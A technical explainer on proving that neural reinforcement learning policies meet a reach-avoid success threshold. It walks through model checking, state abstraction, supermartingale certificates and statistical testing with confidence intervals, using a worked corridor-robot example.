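With these distances, the values 0.95 for *start*, 1 for *goal* and 0 for *broken* prove that "fast" meets its threshold. The same values work for the slow-moving robot, because 0.00095 + 0.999 × 0.95 is exactly 0.95. A certificate can therefore settle the borderline case that interval iteration cannot, provided the arithmetic is exact. Supermartingale certificates, which serve the same purpose in continuous environments, work similarly.

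Chatterjee and colleagues proved their certificate checker correct with the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL and added certificates to Storm. Ordinary interval iteration often produced invalid certificates because of rounding errors, but it did much better with careful rounding and slight smoothing of the updates. Exact strategy iteration always produced valid certificates when it finished. Together, exact strategy iteration and the best variant of interval iteration certified 396 of 447 test cases. The certificates also exposed bugs in Storm's new code during development. They do not cover the translation of a written model description into states and transitions, which nobody has yet verified for this tool, so an error there would give a correct proof about the wrong model.

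### Checking a trained network state by state

This procedure is easy to apply to a neural policy if the model is small enough to list. In *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Gross and Spieker (2024) begin in the start state and compute the network's action probabilities. They add every action with a probability above zero, along with the states it may lead to, and repeat this for each new state. The resulting model contains only the part of the environment that the policy can reach. They then weight the transitions by the action probabilities to get a Markov chain, and pass it to Storm.

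The method only runs the network and never analyses its inside, so the network's size hardly matters. Gross and Spieker used networks with two layers of up to 1,024 neurons. In a simplified version of the video game Freeway, the trained policy got a chicken across a busy road with probability 0.7. The chain had 496 states, and the whole process took 11 seconds. When the actions were left open instead of being fixed by the trained policy, Storm returned 1.0, so the trained policy is well short of the best possible one, which always gets the chicken across.

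COOL-MC, an earlier tool on which the method builds, handled policies with random actions by assuming that they always take their most probable action. For a game in which the player climbs a wall and dodges falling objects, this gave a chain of 8,192 states and a collision probability of 0. Including all of the policy's actions gave a chain of 40,960 states and a collision probability of 1. The unlikely actions matter because, if a climb can go on forever, even a small chance of a wrong move at each step makes a collision certain.

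The second check took about 22 minutes, nearly all of it spent building the chain. Storm built a model with the same number of states in 0.4 seconds when it did not have to query the network. The method also requires a policy without memory, and discrete states and actions.

### Grouping states into regions

If the state includes real numbers such as positions and speeds, there are infinitely many states and the checker cannot query them all. Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, divide the state space into regions. The policy may choose an action with different probabilities at different points in a region, so they compute lower and upper bounds on each action's probability over the whole region. This turns the model into an interval MDP, whose transitions have ranges of probabilities instead of single numbers. The checker uses the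 worst values in each range, which gives an upper bound on the true probability of failure.

A version of the corridor shows how much this can lower the guaranteed value. Suppose the robot can stand anywhere on a stretch of floor at the near end, and goes fast with a probability between 0.2 and 0.7 depending on the spot. An attempt then succeeds with probability 0.42 to 0.72 and breaks the robot with probability 0.016 to 0.031. The true reach probability is at least 0.958 wherever the robot stands. But if the whole stretch is one region, the worst case combines the lowest chance of success with the highest chance of breaking, and gives 0.42/0.451 = 0.931. No spot has both of these values, because going fast more often raises both the chance of success and the chance of breaking. Splitting the range from 0.2 to 0.7 into four equal parts, with one region for each, raises the guaranteed value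 to 0.954, enough for a threshold of 0.95.

Bacci and Parker split regions in this way until the action probabilities within each one are similar enough. They tested networks with two layers of 32 or 64 neurons, in environments where the policy is the only source of randomness. For a car that must keep its distance from the one in front, the upper bound on the probability of a crash within seven steps ranged from 0.62 to 0.031 for the same policy, depending on the shape and fineness of the regions. The tightest bound took two and a half hours to compute. For a pole that the policy must keep upright, the upper bound on the probability of a fall within six steps was 0.057. This is too high to show that the pole stays up in 95 percent of runs, but the policy could still meet that threshold, since the true probability of a fall may be much lower.

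These were typically the longest horizons the program could handle within three hours. Six or seven steps is short for a controller that is supposed to run continuously.

### Predicate abstraction

Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann (2026), in *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, also group states, but without a time limit. Their environments have whole-number variables, and they group states by yes-or-no conditions called predicates, such as "x + y is at most 1". States that satisfy the same predicates form one abstract state. They start with one predicate, which separates unsafe states from the rest.

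An abstract state can make a transition if any state inside it can do so under the policy. The program checks whether such a state exists with a constraint solver, using constraints that include the network itself. It then computes the highest probability of reaching an unsafe state in the abstract model. The abstract model includes every behavior of the real one and usually others, so if this probability is below the limit, the policy is safe.

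If the computed probability of reaching an unsafe state is above the limit, the excess may be real or may result from grouping states together. To find out, the program collects abstract paths to unsafe states, starting with the most likely, until their total probability exceeds the limit. It then checks the paths for flaws. The environment may not allow a path, or the policy may never choose the actions along it. The paths may also all be real but begin in different start states, so that no single start state has the total probability. When the program finds a flaw, it adds predicates that separate the states it wrongly grouped, and starts again. The procedure must end because there are finitely many states to separate. Repeating it with different limits also tightens the upper and lower bounds on the true probability.

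Vinzent and colleagues tested policies with two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 neurons on three kinds of planning task. In the first, the policy stacks blocks that sometimes drop onto the table, and too many blocks on the table counts as unsafe. In the others it slides the tiles of a puzzle, which may slip into forbidden positions, or drives a truck that can drop packages if it carries more than one. Each check could use up to 12 hours and 4 gigabytes of memory. The program completed 16 of the 32 checks, and in another five it narrowed the probability to a range smaller than 0.3. Some of the results were:

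| Task | Neurons per layer | Probability of reaching an unsafe state | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 blocks | 16 | 0.37 to 0.41 | 18 seconds |
| 4 blocks | 32 | 0.25 to 0.27 | 33 seconds |
| 4 blocks | 64 | 0.17 to 0.19 | 2.1 hours |
| 6 blocks | 32 | 0.27 to 0.30 | 4.0 hours |
| 8 blocks | 32 | 0.95 to 1 | 8.7 hours |
| Sliding puzzle | 16 | 0.95 to 1 | 1.5 hours |
| Truck | 16 | 0.1 to 1 | not completed |

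Doubling the width of the policy's layers from 32 to 64 neurons in the four-block task raised the checking time from half a minute to two hours. Policies with a filter that removes impossible actions were particularly hard to check, and 9 of the 13 checks on them ran out of time or memory.

None of the 32 policies would meet a requirement to avoid unsafe states in 95 percent of runs. The lower bound on the probability of reaching an unsafe state was at least 0.1 in every case, so even the incomplete checks are enough to reject them. These policies are not a representative sample of trained policies, because Vinzent and colleagues changed the tasks so that random events could lead to unsafe states, and the original truck task had no randomness. The experiments show that the method can be used to identify unsafe policies, but they include no case where it confirmed that a policy met a 95 percent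 threshold.

Both this method and Bacci and Parker's bound the probability of reaching unsafe states, which covers only the "avoid" half of a reach-avoid requirement. In the corridor, a robot that does not break will reach the goal, so a limit of 5 percent on the probability of breaking is equivalent to a threshold of 95 percent on the probability of arriving. In general, though, a policy could avoid every unsafe state without ever reaching the goal.

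Vinzent and colleagues also tried five general-purpose model checkers, including PRISM and Storm, in various configurations. These programs do not accept neural networks as input, so the researchers had to write the network into the model as an extra component that computes its output step by step. Every attempt ran out of time or memory except Storm on a six-block task with 16 neurons per layer, which took 180 seconds, while the new method took less than 80. The comparison does not include Gross and Spieker's approach of running the network outside the checker, so it is better evidence about this way of encoding networks than about Storm's performance on a finished chain.

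### What blocks larger systems

The main obstacle is the number of states, which multiplies with each added variable. A robot arm with six joints, each rounded to 100 positions, has 10¹² states before the model includes speeds or any object to pick up. Brázdil and colleagues put the practical limit of value iteration at a few million states, beyond which memory runs out as well as time. Chatterjee and colleagues allowed 15 minutes per case in their experiments. Certificates usually took less than a minute for models of up to 100,000 states, but the program usually ran out of time above 10 million.

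A checker does not always need the whole model. Brázdil and colleagues sample runs and build only the states those runs visit. Each state starts with bounds of 0 and 1 on its probability of reaching the goal, and the program updates these bounds along the sampled runs until those for the start state are close enough. If 96 percent of runs provably reach the goal within the part already built, a threshold of 0.95 is met regardless of the rest of the model. For some models, a small fraction of the states is enough. The method helps less when runs spread widely, because no small part of the model then contains most of the probability.

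Grouping states avoids listing them, but the program then has to analyze the network instead of just running it. A typical neuron outputs either zero or a weighted sum of its inputs, and the solver may have to consider both cases. Two layers of 64 neurons allow up to 2¹²⁸ combinations, although solvers can rule out most of them without trying each one. Chance adds work because the probability of a dangerous outcome may be spread over many unlikely paths. In 8 of Vinzent and colleagues' 32 checks, the program had to collect more than 10,000 paths to account for enough probability, and 6 of those 8 did not finish.

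## How can the threshold be proved for a neural policy in a continuous environment?

Bacci and Parker grouped the states of a continuous environment into regions, but they could typically analyse no more than six or seven steps this way. The alternative is to look for a certificate, like those that Chatterjee and colleagues added to Storm for finite models. In a continuous environment, a certificate is a function on states whose properties prove that the policy meets the threshold. A suitable condition on single steps, if it holds in every state, implies a statement about runs of any length.

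### The reach-avoid supermartingale

Žikelić and colleagues introduced a certificate of this kind for reach-avoid requirements. In their systems, the next state depends on the current state, the policy's action and some random noise, which the environment draws afresh at every step. The certificate is a continuous function V that gives each state a number, which we can think of as a level of danger. For a threshold p, it must meet four conditions:

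- V is never negative.
- V is at most 1 in every possible start state.
- V is at least 1/(1 − p) in every bad state. For p = 0.95, this is 20.
- In every state outside the goal where V is below 1/(1 − p), the expected value of V one step later is lower than its current value by at least some fixed amount ε > 0.

Such a function is called a reach-avoid supermartingale, or RASM. It resembles the Lyapunov functions that control engineers use for systems without noise. A Lyapunov function falls at every step, but V may rise after an unlucky step as long as it falls on average.

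### Why it proves the threshold

We can see why the four conditions are enough for p = 0.95 by following V along a run until the run reaches the goal or V reaches 20. V starts at 1 or less, falls by at least ε per step on average before stopping, and cannot go below 0, so the average number of steps before stopping is at most 1/ε. The run therefore stops with probability 1.

It remains to bound how often V climbs to 20. A supermartingale is a random sequence whose expected next value is never higher than its current value. If such a sequence X₀, X₁, X₂, … is never negative, then for any λ > 0

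P(X ever reaches λ) ≤ E[X₀]/λ.

A gambler enters a casino with 1 euro, cannot borrow, and leaves if he ever has 20. None of the bets favour him, so his expected wealth never rises above 1 euro. If he reached 20 euros with probability q, his expected wealth would be at least 20q, so q is at most 1/20. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of bound Ville's inequality.

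V therefore reaches 20 in at most 5 percent of runs. Every bad state has a value of at least 20, so the other runs, at least 95 percent, reach the goal without entering a bad state. The argument needs no time limit. The true probability may be higher than 95 percent, because a run in which V reaches 20 might still avoid the bad states and reach the goal. The method cannot prove a threshold of exactly 1 if there are bad states, since 1/(1 − p) would be infinite.

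### Checking the corridor by hand

For the corridor robot, let V be 1 in *start*, 0 in *goal* and 20 in *broken*. The first three conditions hold for p = 0.95, and only *start* needs a check for the fourth. The expected value of V after one step is

- fast: 0.90 × 0 + 0.04 × 20 + 0.06 × 1 = 0.86
- slow: 0.30 × 0 + 0.01 × 20 + 0.69 × 1 = 0.89

Both are below 1, so both policies meet the threshold of 0.95. The proof doesn't require us to know either reach probability.

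For p = 0.96, V has to be at least 25 in *broken*. The expected next value is then 0.94 for "slow", which passes, and 1.06 for "fast", which fails. No other V would work for "fast". Breaking alone contributes at least 0.04 × 25 = 1 to the expected next value, so V cannot fall from a starting value of 1 or less. This failure is correct, since "fast" succeeds with probability 0.957, which is below the threshold.

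With V at 1 in *start*, the expected value under "fast" falls as long as V in *broken* is below 0.94/0.04 = 23.5. That limit corresponds to a threshold of 1 − 1/23.5 = 0.957, which is exactly the reach probability. Certificates of this kind can therefore prove every threshold below the reach probability for this robot, but not the reach probability itself, because V would no longer fall. The same problem arises for the robot that hardly moves, which has a reach probability of exactly 0.95. Its expected next value is 0.00005 × 20 + 0.999 × 1 = 1, the same as in *start*, so the check fails, although a finite-model certificate could settle the case.

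Without the strict decrease, a robot that waits in *start* forever would get a certificate for reaching the goal. It never breaks, and its V stays at 1, which would be enough if V only had to avoid rising.

The original definition also requires a decrease in states where V equals 1/(1 − p) exactly. *Broken* cannot meet this requirement, because the robot never leaves it. *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (Badings, Koops and colleagues, 2024) omits the requirement, and the conditions above follow that version. Raising V in *broken* to 21 would also solve the problem, since "fast" would still have an expected next value of 0.90.

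### Training a network to be the certificate

V is easy to guess with three states. For a neural policy in a continuous environment, Žikelić and colleagues train a second neural network to serve as V. Their algorithm alternates between a learner, which proposes a policy and a certificate, and a verifier, which checks them.

Ordinary reinforcement learning first trains the policy, with a reward of 1 in the goal set and −1 in the unsafe set. The learner then trains V on a sample of states. Training minimizes a loss that is positive if V is above 1 in a sampled start state, is below 1/(1 − p) in a sampled unsafe state, or does not fall enough elsewhere. The learner estimates V's expected value at the next step by averaging over random draws of the noise. V cannot be negative because the network's last layer outputs only positive numbers.

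The verifier then checks the conditions over the whole state space. If it finds states that violate them, it adds these to the learner's sample, and the loop starts again with a finer grid. The loop ends when the verifier succeeds or time runs out. If time runs out, the algorithm returns "Unknown". Because the proof depends only on the verifier, it holds even if the learner's estimates are rough.

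### From grid points to every state

The verifier can test only finitely many points, so it uses Lipschitz constants to draw conclusions about the states in between. If a function has Lipschitz constant L, moving its input by a distance d changes its output by at most L × d.

Suppose that every state lies within a distance τ of some grid point. Moving from the grid point to the state changes V by at most L_V × τ. It also changes the policy's action by at most L_π × τ, and so the next state by at most L_f × (1 + L_π) × τ, where L_f is the constant of the environment's dynamics. V at the next state then changes by at most L_V times that. Adding up the two changes in V gives τ × K, with

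K = L_V × (L_f × (L_π + 1) + 1).

If the expected value of V falls by more than τ × K at a grid point, it must also fall at every state within τ of that point. To bound the expected value, the verifier divides the range of the noise into small cells, finds an upper bound on V in each cell, and weights these bounds by the cells' probabilities.

The grid can become very large. If L_V is 20 and the other two constants are 1, then K is 60, and τ must be below 1/600 when V falls by 0.1 per step. If the state space has sides of length 1 and distance is the sum of the differences in each coordinate, the grid needs about 360,000 points in two dimensions, 729 million in three and 2 trillion in four.

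*Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes an alternative to using a grid, which is to train certificates on samples and then check them with a constraint solver that has full knowledge of the model. But according to Badings and colleagues, such solvers do not scale to large networks.

Žikelić and colleagues tested their algorithm on three tasks with two-dimensional states, allowing three hours for each. The highest thresholds it proved were 93.3 percent for a simple linear system, 92.1 percent for balancing a pendulum and 90.4 percent for steering past two obstacles. An older kind of certificate, which they trained for reaching the goal and then assessed for safety, gave 83.4 percent and 47.9 percent on the first two tasks and no result on the third. Training for both requirements together therefore helps, but even the new certificates fell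 short of 95 percent in this experiment.

### Why high thresholds are hard

V has to rise from at most 1 in the start states to at least 1/(1 − p) in the bad states. The closer these are to each other, the steeper V must be somewhere in between, so

L_V ≥ (1/(1 − p) − 1) / (distance between start and bad states).

A threshold of 0.999999 requires V to reach a million. A steeper V means a larger K, and the grid must become finer in proportion unless V also falls faster. Badings and colleagues solve this by training the network to output the logarithm of V instead. At a distance of 1, the smallest possible Lipschitz constants are:

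| Threshold | V in bad states | Constant for V | Constant for log V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 20 | 19 | 3.0 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 4.6 |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 9,999 | 9.2 |
| 0.999999 | 1,000,000 | 999,999 | 13.8 |

Let U be the network's output, so that V = exp(U). The conditions become that U is at most 0 in start states and at least log(1/(1 − p)) in bad states, and that log E[exp(U)] one step later is lower than the current U. In the corridor, we can set U to 0 in *start*, 3.0 (log 20) in *broken* and −5 in *goal*. For "fast", the expected value of exp(U) one step after *start* is 0.866. Its logarithm is −0.14, which is below U's value of 0 in *start*, so the certificate is valid.

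Badings and colleagues prove that the verifier can do the comparison on the logarithmic scale. The logarithm would be of little use if it had to be converted back to V before using the grid. An error of a given size in U multiplies V by a fixed factor, so the absolute error is small wherever V is small. The old check applied the steepest slope of V everywhere, even in safe regions where V hardly changes. In their example, with a threshold of 0.9999, the new check works with a grid more than 60 times coarser in each dimension than the old one.

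They also found better bounds on the Lipschitz constants of networks. Finding a network's exact constant is intractable in general, so earlier verifiers multiplied a bound for each layer. This product can be too large, because the neurons that react most strongly in one layer may have little influence on later layers. The new method weights each neuron by its later influence, and also uses the fact that the common ReLU neuron is an average of two simpler functions. For a small example network, the old bound is 10, the weights reduce it to 6, and the two ideas together give 4, which is the exact value. Their verifier also saves time by refining the grid only where a finer one could help. If a point already shows that the candidate certificate is invalid, the verifier sends it back to the learner.

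Badings and colleagues ran each task with ten random seeds, and counted it as a failure if three or more seeds took over 30 minutes. On four two-dimensional tasks, they compared their method with a baseline that lacks the logarithm and the better bounds:

| Task | Highest threshold proved by the baseline | Average time of the new method at 0.999999 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 0.999 | 42 seconds |
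| Linear system, harder layout | none | 175 seconds |
| Pendulum | 0.8 | 137 seconds |
| Avoiding obstacles | 0.8 | 137 seconds |

The lowest threshold tested was 0.8, so "none" means the baseline failed even at that level. Most of the improvement came from the logarithm, which alone was enough to prove a threshold of 0.999999 on three of the four tasks. The better Lipschitz bounds alone never proved one that high.

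Higher dimensions remain a problem. On one three-dimensional task, an extended version of the linear system, the new method proved a threshold of 0.999999 in about eight minutes. On the other, a robot moving in a plane, it proved 0.9999 but failed at 0.999999, and the versions without both improvements failed at every threshold. In a preliminary test with four dimensions, it proved 0.9999 within 90 minutes for only 5 of the 10 seeds.

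### The policy changes, and failure proves nothing

The learner usually trains the policy along with V, so the proof from a successful run of the loop applies to the final policy, which may behave differently from the original. Test results for the original policy do not automatically apply to the final one.

Training only V, with the policy fixed, is harder than training both. Žikelić and colleagues tried this with policies that had received only a fifth of the usual initial training, and found no certificate for any of the three tasks. When the learner could also change the policy, they proved thresholds of 96.7 percent for the linear system and 80.9 percent for avoiding obstacles. They still found no certificate for the pendulum, so the loop needs a reasonable policy to start from. Badings and colleagues later started from policies trained with four other reinforcement learning algorithms.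 They could prove a threshold of 0.999999 for most of these, but found it difficult to choose training settings that worked for every task.

A failed search does not show that the policy misses the threshold. The learner may have overlooked a valid certificate, the network for V may be too small to represent one, or the Lipschitz bounds may have been too loose for the grid. A model checker working on a finite chain can reject a policy, whereas a result of "Unknown" leaves the question open. If the search succeeds, the certificate applies to the model, and Giacobbe and colleagues point out that it may become invalid if the real environment behaves differently. Mallik and Žikelić (2026), in *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs*, construct certificates that cover a range of model parameters, but their algorithms require polynomial dynamics and they tested them only on random walks.

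### Joining certified policies together

A long task can be too difficult to verify with a single certificate. *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2023) therefore divides a task into stages, each with its own policy and certificate. In the paper's test, an agent had to cross a floor of nine rooms between opposite corners without touching the walls, while noise disturbed every step. The earlier algorithm could not prove anything about a single policy trained for the whole journey, and that policy occasionally hit a wall in simulation.

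The new algorithm treats the centres of the rooms as stopping points and trains policies for moving between them. Each certificate holds from every state in the area where its stage begins, so it doesn't matter exactly where the previous stage ended, and the probabilities can be multiplied. The algorithm works through the stopping points in order, keeps the best proven probability for each, and skips routes that have already fallen below the required threshold. The best route had three stages, with proven probabilities of 72.3, 61.5 and 74.5 percent, or about 33 percent for the whole journey. The verifier failed on the simplest route, through the bottom right room, so choosing a route by hand would have been risky.

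The proven probability of 33 percent is far below 95 percent, although none of the simulated runs shown in the paper touched a wall. To guarantee 95 percent over three equally difficult stages, each stage would need about 98.3 percent, and over ten stages, about 99.5 percent. A long task can therefore need thresholds that seem excessive for a single stage.

The paper also proves a tighter bound on the probability of failure from the same certificate. Suppose the expected value of V falls to at most a fraction γ of its current value at each step, and V can rise only by a limited amount per step. A run then needs at least N steps, for some N, to get from a start state to a bad one. Over those steps the expected value of V falls to at most γᴺ of its starting value, so the probability of failure is at most γᴺ × (1 − p) instead of 1 − p. For the nine rooms, with γ = 0.99 and typical values for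 the other quantities, a certificate for 99 percent proves 99.87 percent.

The same reasoning works in the corridor. "Fast" needs at least one step to break, and the expected value of V after that step is 0.86. The probability of failure is at most 0.86/20 = 0.043, so the certificate for 0.95 also proves the higher threshold of 0.957.

### Larger systems

*Training with Hard Constraints* (Kong, Escobar and colleagues, 2026) handles systems with up to five dimensions. It works in continuous time, where noise acts at every moment, so the certificate V has to fall at a certain expected rate instead of by an amount per step. The method divides the state space into cells and computes how badly V could violate the conditions in each. The training loss is the sum of these worst cases, so once it reaches zero, V is a valid certificate and no separate verifier is needed. The method splits the cells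 with the worst violations and merges neighbouring cells that satisfy the conditions by a wide margin.

Kong and colleagues proved a threshold of 0.95 for a standard model of random growth whose number of dimensions is easy to vary. This took about 11 minutes in three dimensions, 71 minutes in four and 32 hours in five. The earlier method of Neustroev and colleagues ran out of memory in three dimensions. Kong and colleagues also trained a policy and certificate together for a more realistic task, in which a tilt-rotor aircraft changes from near-hover to forward flight. This model had three dimensions, and training took 23 hours. In simulation, the policies trained this way succeeded in every run, so the proven 0.95 may be well below the true probability.

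For ten dimensions, they drew a million random states instead of checking every state, and adjusted the last layer of V until the conditions held at all the sampled states. This took about a minute and a half and gives a probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee. With confidence 1 − 10⁻⁹, the conditions hold everywhere except on a set that makes up at most 0.013 percent of the state space, as measured by the sampling distribution. The required number of samples does not depend on the number of dimensions.

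The success probability would be above 0.9999 if the conditions also held in the remaining set, but this is not guaranteed. Even a tiny set can matter a great deal if it lies in a doorway that every run must pass through. Unlike a full certificate, this method therefore does not prove a threshold for the policy. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) describes a similar trade-off for safety certificates in general. Checks based on sampled runs bound how often violations occur but may miss the worst case, while worst-case checks require known dynamics or additional assumptions about the certificate.

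Reinforcement learning might also make certificates easier to find. Many of its algorithms already train a value function, which estimates the future reward from each state. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) proves that with a suitable reward, subtracting this function from a constant gives a valid certificate. For a policy that should reach a goal and stay there, the reward is 1 for every step in the goal. The value then rises on average as the policy gets closer, so the constant minus the value falls, as a certificate must. One would still have to check the result, but wouldn't have to search for V separately. So far, the theorem covers only requirements that the policy meets with probability 1, not thresholds such as 0.95, and the experiments used finite grid worlds.

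## How many test runs does it take to show that the threshold is met?

Model checkers and certificates both need the rules of the environment. Often we have only a simulator or the robot itself, so we run the policy many times and count the successes, which is called statistical model checking. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, note that this method avoids the state explosion problem because it doesn't need to store the states. However, its verdict can be wrong by chance, and how often this happens depends on the number of runs.

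The calculations below assume that runs are independent and that each succeeds with the same probability, the policy's reach probability. Each run therefore needs its own random start state and noise, and nothing may carry over from one run to the next. If a robot does several jobs in a row and each affects the next, *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026) recommends treating the whole sequence as one run.

### The threshold and the confidence level

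A test involves two percentages, which are easy to confuse because both are often set at 95. The threshold applies to the policy, which must reach the goal in at least 95 percent of its runs. The confidence level is how often the test must fail a policy that misses the threshold, here at least 95 percent of the time. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) separates the two in a test for buyers who cannot look inside the policy they are buying. The threshold expresses how much risk the buyer will tolerate in use, and the confidence level limits the uncertainty that comes from a limited number of test runs.

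The simplest test accepts a policy if all of n runs succeed. With reach probability p, this happens with probability pⁿ. For every policy below 0.95 it is less than 0.95ⁿ, so we need the smallest n for which 0.95ⁿ is at most 0.05:

n ≥ log 0.05 / log 0.95 = 58.4.

So 59 successes in a row support a threshold of 0.95 at 95 percent confidence. The same formula gives the other entries:

| Threshold | 90% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
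|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 45 | 59 | 90 |
| 0.99 | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.999 | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.999999 | 2.3 million | 3.0 million | 4.6 million |

Raising the confidence level from 90 to 99 percent only doubles the number of runs needed, but the number grows much faster as the threshold p approaches 1. At 95 percent confidence it is roughly 3/(1 − p), so cutting the allowed failure probability to a tenth takes ten times as many runs.

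A policy that passes a test at the 95 percent confidence level does not necessarily have a 95 percent chance of meeting the threshold. Suppose nine out of ten candidate policies have a reach probability of 0.94 and the tenth has 0.96. Each weaker policy passes the 59-run test with probability 0.026, and the better one passes with probability 0.090. Because there are nine times as many weaker policies, 72 percent of the policies that pass are below the threshold.

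### Good policies often fail the test

Both corridor policies meet the threshold of 0.95, but "fast" has only an 8 percent chance of completing 59 runs without a failure, and "slow" has a 14 percent chance. A policy needs a reach probability of about 0.988 to have an even chance of passing this test, so a failed test is weak evidence that a policy misses the threshold.

Allowing some failures helps if we fix the number in advance and add more runs. With one failure allowed in n runs, a policy that reaches a good state with probability 0.95 passes with probability 0.95ⁿ + n × 0.05 × 0.95ⁿ⁻¹, which first falls below 0.05 at n = 93. With two failures allowed, this takes 124 runs.

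| Failures allowed | Runs | "fast" passes | "slow" passes | A policy at 0.99 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 8% | 14% | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 9% | 19% | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 10% | 23% | 87% |

For the policy at 0.99, 124 runs are plenty. "Fast" needs far more, because its reach probability of 0.957 is so close to the threshold. A standard approximation for the number of runs that gives a policy an 80 percent chance of passing is

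n ≈ [(1.645 × √(0.95 × 0.05) + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.95)]²,

where 1.645 comes from the confidence level and 0.84 from the 80 percent. This gives about 800 runs for "slow" and about 5,000 for "fast". Halving the distance to the threshold roughly quadruples the number. With the probabilities in hand, the same question took one line of algebra.

### Confidence intervals

A confidence interval gives a range for the reach probability p instead of a pass or fail result. Budde and colleagues recommend the Clopper-Pearson interval, which uses exact binomial probabilities. At 95 percent confidence, its lower end is the value of p at which a result at least as good as the observed one would have probability 0.05. For 59 successes in 59 runs, solving p⁵⁹ = 0.05 gives a lower end of 0.9505. The policy passes because this is above the threshold of 0.95. The zero-failure rule is the special case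 of this test in which every run succeeds.

Most software reports a two-sided interval, which assigns half of the 5 percent error to an upper bound that is irrelevant to a minimum requirement. With 59 clean runs, the lower bound is 0.939, and it takes 72 clean runs to raise it above 0.95.

A common alternative is the Okamoto bound, a special case of Hoeffding's inequality. After n runs, the observed share of successes exceeds the true probability by ε or more with probability at most

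e^(−2nε²).

The Okamoto bound is simple and always valid, but it doesn't account for results varying less when p is close to 0 or 1. Budde and colleagues calculate that estimating a probability to within 0.01 at 95 percent confidence takes 18,445 runs with the Okamoto bound but at most 9,701 with Clopper-Pearson, whose worst case is when half of the runs succeed. The gap is wider for high thresholds. The Okamoto bound requires 600 runs without a failure to support a threshold of 0.95, ten times as many as necessary, and about 1.5 trillion to support 0.999999.

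The normal interval found in textbooks has the opposite problem, because it is often too narrow. With p̂ as the observed share of successes, it is

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n).

If all runs succeed, p̂ is 1 and the interval has zero width. Ten successes in ten runs would then imply that the policy never fails, even though a policy that succeeds with probability 0.95 produces that result 60 percent of the time.

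The Wilson interval fixes this defect and is popular in robotics, but Budde and colleagues also classify it as unsound, because it reaches its confidence level only on average over all values of p and falls short for some of them. With a one-sided Wilson bound at 95 percent confidence, 52 runs without a failure are enough to support a threshold of 0.95, but policies just below the threshold pass this test almost 7 percent of the time instead of 5 percent.

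Established tools make these mistakes as well. Budde and colleagues looked up the default methods of 11 statistical model checkers, for the case where the user fixes the number of runs and the case where the user fixes the acceptable error:

| Tool | User fixes the number of runs | User fixes the error |
|---|---|---|
| COSMOS, UPPAAL SMC | sound | unsound |
| Plasma Lab | sound but wasteful | sound but wasteful |
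| C-SMC | sound but wasteful | not available |
| MODES (earlier version) | sound but wasteful | not proved sound |
| SBIP | unsound | sound but wasteful |
| PRISM, FIG | unsound | unsound |
| HYPEG, MultiVeSta | not available | unsound |
| SMC Storm | not available | not proved sound |

"Wasteful" refers to the Okamoto bound. PRISM's entry covers only its simulation mode, not its numerical methods for complete models. Budde and colleagues added the methods they recommend to a new version of their own tool, MODES.

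### Stopping early

Changing the test after seeing the results can raise the chance of passing a policy that misses the threshold. A tester might do this by stopping early after 40 successes in a row, or by adding 34 runs and allowing one failure after a 59-run test fails on a single run. For example, a tester might check a policy whose success probability is just below 0.95 after 59 runs for no failures, after 93 for at most one and after 124 for at most two, stopping at the first pass. Each check alone has an error of at most 5 percent, but the policy passes at least one of them with probability 9.3 percent.

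Stopping as soon as the interval is narrow enough, as UPPAAL SMC does by default, is also unsound, even with Clopper-Pearson intervals. The interval is narrower when nearly all runs have succeeded, so a lucky streak can make the program stop while its estimate is too high. One sound alternative is to allocate part of the permitted error to a rough first estimate, use it to calculate how many runs are necessary, and then carry out all of them.

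Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test checks after every run whether there is enough evidence to decide. The tester picks one success probability above the threshold and one below, say 0.96 and 0.94, and tracks how many times more likely the results are under the first than under the second. This ratio starts at 1, and each success multiplies it by 0.96/0.94 while each failure multiplies it by 0.04/0.06. For error rates of 5 percent, the test accepts the policy once the ratio reaches 19 and rejects it once the ratio falls to 1/19. Acceptance takes 140 runs if none fail, and each failure cancels about 19 successes. If the policy's true success probability is 0.96, the test needs about 660 runs on average, roughly half as many as a fixed-length test with the same error rates.

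The range between 0.94 and 0.96 is the indifference region, where the test's error limits don't apply. "Fast" lies inside it, so this test may reject "fast" more than 5 percent of the time. Narrowing the region to 0.95 to 0.957 would limit how often the test rejects "fast", but even with only an 80 percent chance of accepting it, a sequential test would need about 3,100 runs on average.

*Statistically Model Checking PCTL Specifications on Markov Decision Processes via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Roohi and colleagues, 2020) does not use an indifference region. Its method continues until the evidence is clear, so a policy close to the threshold needs more runs. The method must assume that the true probability is not exactly equal to the threshold, because no number of runs would settle that case. The robot that hardly moves is such a case, since its reach probability is exactly 0.95.

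Ville's inequality, which limits the probability that a supermartingale certificate ever reaches 20, also gives a test that we can stop at any time. We start with a stake of 1 and multiply it by 0.99/0.95 after each success and by 0.01/0.05 after each failure. For a policy that succeeds with probability 0.95, the stake stays the same on average, since 0.95 × 0.99/0.95 + 0.05 × 0.01/0.05 = 1. For a worse policy, it shrinks on average. In either case, the probability that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 5 percent, however often we check it. Reaching 20 takes 73 runs without a failure, compared with 59 for the test that we can't stop at any time. Each failure means we need 39 more successes, but it no longer ends the test.

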